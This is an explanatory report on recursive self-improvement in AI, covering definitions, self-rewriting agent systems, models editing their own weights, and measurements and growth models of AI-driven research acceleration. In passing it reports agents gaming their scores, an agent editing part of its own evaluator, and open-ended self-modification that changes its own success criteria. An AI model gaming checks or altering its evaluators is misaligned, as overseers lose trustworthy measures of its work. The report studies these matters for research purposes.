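# Self-Modifying AI Systems: Whether They Can Be Safe, and Who Would Gain

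## What is a self-modifying AI system, and what could it enhance?

A self-modifying AI system makes lasting changes to its own code, tools, memory, training process or weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or designs the system that will replace it. If it becomes better at building AI systems, it can use that ability to make further improvements, and its successor may do the same. This possible loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, when no machine could attempt it, but parts of the loop are now routine engineering. Supporters expect RSI to bring cures for diseases and very fast economic growth. Others fear that people will lose control of the process, or that a few companies will keep most of the gains.

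### The parts of a present-day system

Most of these systems are built around a language model, a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one small piece at a time. By repeating this, it can produce an essay, a proof or a computer program. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are set during training and number many billions in a large model. In the longest stage of training, the model predicts the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved those predictions.

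Later stages of training reward whole answers. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics to training on questions whose answers a computer can check. The model writes an attempt, a program checks the result, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct results. After a company releases a model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed, however many people use it.

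*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal in a loop. The agent observes the state of its files or tools, chooses an action such as running some code, looks at the result, and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers once and stops is therefore not an agent. The program around the model that makes this loop possible is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. It holds the instructions, tool definitions, stored memories and stopping rules. All of this is ordinary text and code, so people can read it and the agent can edit it.

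A self-modifying system also has an evaluator, which may be a set of tests, another model or a person, that decides whether to keep a proposed change. Chen and colleagues include the evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, because "better" has no meaning without one.

### What a system can change

The smallest change a system can make is to its answer on a single task. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a model drafts an answer, criticises the draft and rewrites it. Chen and colleagues describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which this kind of refinement improved fluency and style more than faithfulness to the original. Because the system is unchanged once the task ends, this is not self-modification, though papers often call it self-improvement.

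Changes to the scaffold and memory do last. In a simple case, an agent records a mistake in its notes and reads them before its next job. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, goes much further by having a coding agent rewrite its own program. The system tests each new version on a set of programming tasks and saves the working ones in an archive, from which it builds later versions. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

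A system can also help to change its weights. STaR, a method from 2022, has a model write out step-by-step solutions to problems, keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, trains the model on them, and then repeats the cycle. The model produced the training data, but people wrote the training program and decided to run it. In test-time training, an in-between case, a system adjusts its weights while it is in use, and the adjustment may last only for a session.

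Finally, a system can change the research process that makes its successor. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it was merging into its codebase. This code need not change the model that wrote it, but some of it is used to build the next one. People at the company still choose most of the research directions.

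These levels differ in speed and in how easily anyone can inspect them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another survey, describes changes to the model's weights as the slower loop and changes to prompts, memory and tools as the faster one. An engineer can read an edit to a scaffold line by line, but people mostly learn what a change to billions of weights did by testing the result.

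Some researchers use a narrower definition. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) counts a system as self-improving only if it reads the record of its own performance, uses that record to modify its own data, scaffold or weights, starts the next round from the modified version, and reports a measured result on a named benchmark. Among papers from 2022 to August 2026, 45 systems met all four conditions. The third condition matters most because without it a system may improve, but not recursively.

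A system might also change its evaluator. As long as the test stays fixed and outside the system, anyone can see whether the scores went up. Chen and colleagues call self-modification under such a test bounded self-refinement. They contrast it with open-ended RSI, in which a system alters both itself and the criteria by which it judges an improvement, so there is no fixed standard to measure against. Nearly all of the papers they surveyed describe the bounded kind, with a person auditing the outcomes.

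### From Good's argument to seed AI

In 1965, Good, who had worked alongside Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain to people how they can control it. Later writers often drop this condition. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* includes it when quoting Good, but *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a dated list of quotations, ends his sentence just before it.

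Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If a machine designs better than people do, it could take the next step, but that doesn't establish how large the later steps would be. The argument also needs a premise that the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in 2010 and called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the designer's ability, progress from one machine to the next levels off. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this reply to Good in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and add that a shortage of another input, such as computing power or data, could also stall the loop.

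Good started from a machine already far more intelligent than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, was interested in how a less capable system might reach that level. His "seed AI" is, in a definition that Cunningham quotes, "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". At first, a seed AI would be a worse programmer than the people who built it. It would work on small parts of itself, judged by clear measures that its programmers supplied, and they would account for most of the progress for a long time.

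Yudkowsky contrasted this with the growth of human culture, in which knowledge accumulates while human brains stay much the same. In a seed AI, the system making the improvements would itself improve. Yudkowsky did not present this as an easy route to intelligence, because self-improvement works only once the system is already quite intelligent.

Some of that description fits 2026 well, since AI systems did begin with small jobs that had clear measures of success, under the direction of programmers. But it is wrong about self-understanding. Today's language models are trained on text, nobody designed them to understand their own workings, and their makers can explain only part of what goes on inside them.

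### What counts as recursive self-improvement

Everyone who uses the term means that AI abilities feed back into better AI, but they disagree about how much feedback qualifies. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback. In their Anthropic essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reserve it for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy. The researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, meaning that the percentage growth rate keeps rising.

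Whether RSI has already happened depends on the definition. If any feedback counts, it happened some time ago, but Cunningham and colleagues note that a definition this loose could cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity. If RSI requires full autonomy, it had not happened by mid-2026, when Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet". Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated in September 2026 that the feedback was too weak to sustain accelerating growth by itself, though it was apparently getting stronger.

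Autonomy and acceleration can also occur without each other. A laboratory with no people in it might make slower progress every year as ideas ran out, while one in which people still chose every project might speed up for a long time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore places the start of self-amplifying feedback at the point where a small gain in research ability produces enough extra research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, rather than at a particular level of intelligence.

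Even individual authors and companies use the term "RSI" inconsistently. Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" RSI, in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories merely see their productivity compound. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, remarked that OpenAI published an article about RSI without spelling out the initials. Readers can therefore learn very little from a company's announcement that it has achieved RSI until the company specifies which kind.

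The word "self" is also ambiguous. A forum post, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, separates an "easy" version, in which AI systems replace human researchers and build other, better AI, from a "hard" version, in which a system redesigns itself and keeps its memories and goals. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean only that the process of improvement refers back to itself, which implies nothing about identity. That usage is sensible, but it leaves open whether memories and goals carry over, as the hard version assumes they do. A successor built from scratch has its predecessor's goals only if the building process put them there.

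The broad usage of "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) causes the least trouble. It covers any self-modification, or design of a successor, in which each improved version helps make the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term this way, applying it to cases where people still do almost all the work, cases where they do none, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. A separate term, "self-sustaining acceleration", covers the stronger claim that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as researchers or computing power.

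### Three meanings of radical enhancement

Radical enhancement is improvement far beyond the present human range, and writers on AI apply the idea to at least three things. Good had the machine's own abilities in mind. Economists apply it to science and production. The world economy grows by roughly 3% a year; in the definitions Cunningham collects, William Nordhaus sets the threshold for an economic "singularity" at 20% a year, and Tom Davidson defines "explosive growth" as more than 30%. Philosophers who write about enhancement usually mean human bodies and minds: much longer lives, far better memories, perhaps emotions nobody has yet felt.

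Success in one of these does not guarantee the others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as doing well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that most valuable work requires. They think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities in the near term. There could be breakthroughs in mathematics while messier fields progress slowly. Anthropic hopes that systems able to automate AI research would apply their skills to the rest of science and help run better drug trials, but acknowledges that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

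People also disagree about whether successful human enhancement would be welcome. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in *Humanity's End* (2010), accepts moderate enhancement but rejects the radical kind. His central idea is that some experiences and ways of living are valuable for beings of a particular sort. People care about friendships, projects and achievements that suit human lives and limits. Someone changed enough might stop caring about them, and would then have lost what made their life worth having, even if every measurable ability had improved. His later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), adds that more of an ability is not always worth more to the person who has it, even when it is more useful.

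Nick Bostrom, by contrast, argues in "Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up" (2008) that it could be very good for people to acquire capacities for health, thought and emotion that greatly exceed what any present human can reach without new technology. If a better memory or another healthy decade is good for someone within the human range, it would be strange for the benefit to stop exactly where that range ends. Bostrom and Toby Ord had turned this idea into a "reversal test" in 2006. Under the test, anyone who thinks raising some human trait would be bad should say whether lowering it would be good and, if not, explain why the present level is best.

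Agar's answer to the test is that human values developed around human abilities, so it is no coincidence that the two fit. This answer works better against sudden transformation than against gradual change, because a person's values could grow along with gradually changing abilities, much as a child's do on the way to adulthood. The two philosophers disagree about whether to judge the result by the values of the person who chooses the change or those of the person who comes out of it. More capable AI would not settle that disagreement, though it might mean that people actually face the choice. Defending human enhancement also does not imply confidence in AI, since Bostrom is among the best-known writers on the dangers of machine superintelligence.

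An agent that edits its own tools is still a long way from any of these enhancements. It is not yet known whether each improvement will make the next one easier or whether progress will slow as the easy improvements run out. If the process does speed up, every later version, including those no person designed, must keep whatever made the first one safe, including its goals and its readiness to accept correction. The system's owners will get the gains first. How many other people benefit depends on markets and politics, and the owners may be tempted by the chance to keep the gains and let the system modify itself faster than anyone can check.

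## How far do AI systems already improve themselves?

By late 2026, AI systems had greatly improved their own scaffolds and taken over much of the work of building new models. They had gained less from directly editing their own weights. In almost every case, people chose the goal and supplied the test for improvement.

### Agents that rewrite their scaffolds

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for real AI systems. A new search tool, for example, might help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its model was trained. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

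Their system starts with one simple agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. It then repeats the following cycle:

1. The system picks a parent from its archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a child agent.
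3. The system tries the child on ten programming tasks, and gives the more promising children up to 200.
4. Any child that can still edit a codebase joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, up from 20%. This benchmark gives an agent a real bug report from an open-source project and checks the fix with the project's own tests. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were ordinary engineering, such as viewing part of a file instead of the whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. They also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the search, the evolved scaffold scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% for the original.

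Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. When only the original agent could make changes, the gains soon tapered off, which is some of the best evidence that the recursion itself helped. When the system kept only its latest version, a bad change made later progress harder. In the full system, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

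The agents could not edit the loop's rules for choosing parents, and a single run was slow, taking about two weeks. A higher coding score suggests that an agent is better at modifying itself only because editing a scaffold is a coding task, so improvement in a subject like chemistry would not suggest the same.

Later systems loosened some of these limits. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which lets agents edit the procedure that produces the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. *递归自我改进* ("Recursive self-improvement", 2026), a Chinese survey from Huxiu, reports on two more systems from autumn 2026. RRSI screens out changes that merely exploit a benchmark, and gained up to 4.3 points on benchmarks it had not trained against. ELITE compares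 the code of several variants and merges the compatible parts, without running each variant on tasks. It raised an agent's score from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench.

In that comparison, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, so ELITE's advantage was speed. It took about a ninth of the Darwin Gödel Machine's running time and a third of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's. The starting agent scored 60% on the harder test, already above the Darwin Gödel Machine's best 2025 result on the easier one. Much of the progress since then has probably come from stronger models inside the scaffolds, and the scaffold loops did not create those models.

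### AIDE² and the test of recursion

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that the company Weco AI designed to improve an agent's research ability instead of its general programming ability. An inner agent tries to improve the code for a task, such as training a small model, within a fixed dollar budget. The inner agent sees a public score as it works, but the system grades it on private data. An outer agent reads the earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one.

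Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike anything in the selection tasks. However, an intermediate version did better than the final one on two of the four.

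The initial agent always built on its highest-scoring solution and pasted its full history into each prompt. The final agent keeps several strategies going and works from a short summary, which cut the typical prompt to between a seventh and a fiftieth of its former length. One accepted change, a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores, never altered a choice when the researchers replayed it. The agent also patched a scoring script that crashed whenever one test case failed. The repair was sensible, but it shows that the agent could edit part of its evaluator. On a separate set of tasks, the rate at which the agents gamed their scores fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for this.

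Srikanth and colleagues call the whole process recursive self-improvement, but Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run. Each accepted version became the code that the agent edited next, so the run doesn't show improved versions helping to make later ones.

The researchers tested that separately, in what they call an ignition test. An improved agent did the rewriting in three runs, and the human-built agent did it in another three. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-built one. The result is inconclusive with so few runs, and the researchers found more runs too expensive. The Darwin Gödel Machine did benefit when improved agents took over the rewriting, but it started with a very basic agent, which had more room to get better at it. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that nobody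 has yet established a full mechanism for turning progress on research tasks into lasting gains in research ability.

### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) had a model write new values for its own weights, with no further training allowed. They used Qwen3.5, an open model, in sizes up to 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice math problems. It could run code to inspect and change its weights, and could run itself 20 times, for instance to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

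The 27-billion-parameter model's main fault was that it often failed to stop writing. On one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. In its first successful session, it compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, then slightly weakened the difference in one early layer. Accuracy on 490 new problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

A second series of eight sessions added a check on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit its edit. The model submitted an edit in three sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points by increasing one kind of setting by the same amount in many layers.

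Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so the later edits did not build on the earlier ones, and the rise is little evidence of whether such gains would compound. More of the edited model's answers finished within the limit, so part of the improvement came from correcting a fault rather than from new mathematical skill.

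Smaller versions of the model failed. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edits. The 4-billion model added random noise to its weights, after which it solved nothing in its own tests, and it withdrew its edits only at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so its tests could not reveal the damage. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, but they base this on one family of models and very few sessions at each size.

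They also damaged a copy of the 27-billion model by overwriting a small block of its weights with noise, after which it solved no problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the faulty block and capped its extreme values. After its repair, the copy's accuracy was 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the intact model. The change to the faulty block alone would have restored accuracy to 55.0%, but the model also made unnecessary changes elsewhere that lowered it by 22 points, and its own tests missed the harm.

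### AI in Anthropic's research

The large improvements in weights still come from training runs, but AI systems now contribute to the research behind those runs. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures from inside a leading company. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

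Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing, and partly because people are poor at estimating such effects.

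Tests with a fixed goal give clearer results. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. The size of the gain depends on how slow the original program was, so real training runs did not necessarily become 52 times faster. The comparison between models and people is still fair.

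Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the performance gap between a model trained with poor supervision and one trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

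Skill at deciding what to do next is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone down an unproductive path, and had various models suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. This comparison favours the models, because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. On a control set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the copy of Claude rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

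If every research decision resembled one set or the other, a model with these two scores would beat the researchers overall only if more than about two-thirds of the researchers' decisions were bad. The model would be useful as a second opinion when a project is stuck, but the results don't support putting it in charge.

### Choosing experiments under controlled conditions

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compares AI models with outside experts on eight AI research tasks. The model or person being tested only designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs all the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a chip widely used in AI research. The human baseline for each task is the best attempt from a group of 24 experts.

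The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the chip time to reach a comparable score. Efficiency by this measure doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months afterwards. The quality of the final result, regardless of chip time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

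None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions. Most of the better model submissions combined known methods. People have cited the models' lack of new ideas as a reason to expect AI-led research to stall, but forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent much.

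The test also favors the models because every task comes with a quick and reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two models fell by roughly half, though the sample was too small for statistical significance. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from chance. In the strongest human attempts, the experts began by measuring how much the results varied between repeated runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

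### METR's assessment of Anthropic

More code and better experiments matter to recursive self-improvement only if they make models improve faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to find out whether they do. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

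METR's main measure was an Anthropic index of model capabilities based on benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

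The cause is less certain than the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. The baseline also includes months when Claude was already writing some of the company's code, so the figure of 1.9 does not compare research with AI to research without it.

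Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions, but it notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, especially for the 80% figure.

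*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that Anthropic's public report in August described the company's research speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had access to the private version, used one of its indicators to calculate a figure of 1.97, which Anthropic's own publications had not revealed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

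Anthropic's figures are smaller for measures closer to the finished model: eight times as much code, perhaps four times as much output by the staff's own estimate, and about twice the rate of improvement. The figures cover different months and measure different things, but the pattern makes sense because code is only one input to research. When code is written faster, people still have to wait for experiments to finish and for colleagues to review the results. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though this doesn't settle whether the acceleration could sustain itself.

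### What people still do

People still choose most of the problems. Anthropic's staff think they are still better than AI at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models ready-made tasks in TasteVal, so it does not test whether a model can find a problem worth solving. That ability is hard to test because experts disagree about which problems are worth solving. Anthropic built a separate benchmark from experienced researchers' preferences between proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that other researchers would agree with its answers only 77% of the time.

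People also supply the computing power. Weco gave AIDE² a fixed budget for each task, and its researchers left the question of recursion open because more runs would have cost too much. An agent can learn to use its budget more efficiently, as AIDE² did with shorter prompts, but people set the budget in all these experiments. For a full-size model, companies also have to obtain chips, buildings and electricity.

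People judge the results that programs can't easily score. Huxiu reports that AI writes more than 75% of Google's production code, but that only 11.9% of proposed code changes involve little human interaction. At Anthropic, human review has become a bottleneck because Claude produces code faster than people can read it. Claude now checks each proposed change as well. Anthropic tested this check on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its public chat service.

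## Would each improvement speed up the next?

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed suggests that AI already helps to make better AI. The finding doesn't show whether progress would keep speeding up if companies stopped adding researchers and chips. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated a version of this question on a blog in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one AI able to rewrite itself might go from below human ability to far above it very quickly. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, so a single project was unlikely to get ahead of everyone else. They argued largely from analogies with evolution and past economic growth, because no AI system was yet doing AI research. Economists have since reduced much of the disagreement to a question about a few measurable quantities.

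### The growth model

Cunningham and colleagues build their model in stages, starting with algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency doubles, training a model to a given level takes half as much computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, the computing power needed to train a model to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of about 700.

At first the model has only human researchers, who add some amount of efficiency each year. The efficiency they have already reached may make the next improvement easier or harder to find. An elasticity measures this effect as the percentage change in the yearly improvement when existing efficiency is 1% higher and everything else is the same. If the elasticity is 1, efficiency grows at a constant percentage rate. In industries from farming to semiconductors, economists have found values well below 1, so growth has stayed steady only because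 companies kept increasing their research effort. Studies of software and AI algorithms suggest the same pattern.

The next stage adds AI capabilities. Efficiency and training compute determine how capable a model is, and a more capable model helps researchers improve efficiency further. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1% more efficiency raised capability by 2%, and 1% more capability raised the yearly improvement by 0.2%, the loop would contribute 0.4. The total elasticity is this contribution plus the direct effect from the first stage, and acceleration sustains itself only if the total exceeds 1.

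Suppose the total elasticity stays at 0.9 while efficiency rises a hundredfold. The growth rate is proportional to efficiency raised to the power of the total elasticity minus one, so it falls to 0.63 times its starting value (100 to the power of −0.1). With a total elasticity of 1.1, it rises to 1.58 times its starting value.

These two cases would be hard to tell apart at first. If efficiency initially tripled every year, the hundredfold gain would take about 5.3 years with an elasticity of 0.9 and 3.4 years with 1.1. With 1.1, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about nine years, so in practice the elasticity would have to fall before then.

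Companies have also been adding researchers and chips very quickly, which can speed up progress for years even when the total elasticity is below 1.

### The calibration

To put numbers into the model, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing for experiments into one quantity, research effort. Acceleration then sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

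- **The return to research** is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- **The response of capability to efficiency** is about 6.5. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. Models trained with three times as much computing score about 7 points higher, and Cunningham and colleagues assume that tripling efficiency has the same effect.
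- **The response of research effort to capability** is the number nobody has measured well.

With the first two numbers at 1 and 6.5, the third must exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

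To roughly estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Studies from the time of the older model had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers, while Anthropic's staff later reported working four times as fast with Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, tripling efficiency would multiply research effort by only about 1.9, but research effort would have to triple to keep the growth rate constant.

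In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose". The fourfold figure comes from the staff survey that accompanied another model, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the public cannot tell what Anthropic means by the figure or how carefully it ran the survey. Speeding up staff also raises research effort less than proportionally, because research needs computing too. If staff and computing matter equally, making staff four times as productive only doubles research effort, and the result falls to about 4% per point.

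Other uncertainties could reverse the conclusion. The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table applies the same formula to four of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
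|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of training, 2026 estimate) | 2.10 | 7% |

Under the tenfold estimate, 9% per point would already be enough. But research effort has probably grown more than threefold in the past year. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort is growing faster, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

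The 9% is also an average over a period when AI systems were becoming much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones did. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Cotra's reading of METR's data

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) draws a more dramatic conclusion from METR's assessment of Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast.

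Capability depends on both better algorithms and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. For example, if the two used to contribute equally, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

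Better algorithms in turn depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter about equally, so the rate of progress varies with the square root of the researchers' speed. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speedup has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of faster progress, the speedup is now perhaps tenfold by Cotra's estimate and about twelvefold according to informal reports from Anthropic's staff. If AI continues to speed up researchers at this rate, the simplest extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

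A twelvefold speedup would bring the calibration close to its threshold, because research effort would have to rise almost twelvefold to average 15% per point over 16 points. But the staff's figure applies to newer internal models, which presumably score more than 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it measures how fast people work rather than total research effort.

The squaring in Cotra's argument makes its result sensitive to METR's headline number. With METR's lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, the same steps imply that researchers work only about three times as fast, even if AI caused all of the acceleration.

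Computing for experiments may also have grown faster than Cotra assumes. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that when researchers become more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing to test their ideas. Tadepalli calculates that this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to below 50%. METR's confidence that computing is not the main cause applies only to *training* compute, not to compute for experiments. Tadepalli's argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, so figures on its actual research computing would test it.

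The extrapolation also holds only if the speedup keeps growing quickly. A single jump to a tenfold speedup would raise the pace of research for a while, but the pace would then fall as good ideas became scarcer. A year of faster progress could occur whether the total elasticity is above or below 1.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, nevertheless changed their forecasts sharply after METR's report. They estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now all expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human team and no AI.

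They reached their new dates by several methods, including extrapolating the speedup the staff reported and the gain in research per index point. The results range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because several of the methods use the same data from one company.

### Experiments

Faster researchers are of little use if they lack the computing power to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well researchers' work can replace computing. It is above 1 if extra thought can make up for missing experiments, for instance through better design or smaller tests. If it is below 1, computing limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are.

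The elasticity of substitution between work and computing can greatly affect how much AI increases research effort. Suppose the two matter equally, and AI increases the amount of work tenfold while computing stays fixed. Total research effort then rises 4.6-fold if the elasticity is 2.58, but only 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. At 0.5, research effort could never more than double, however much work AI added. At zero, the extra work would add nothing.

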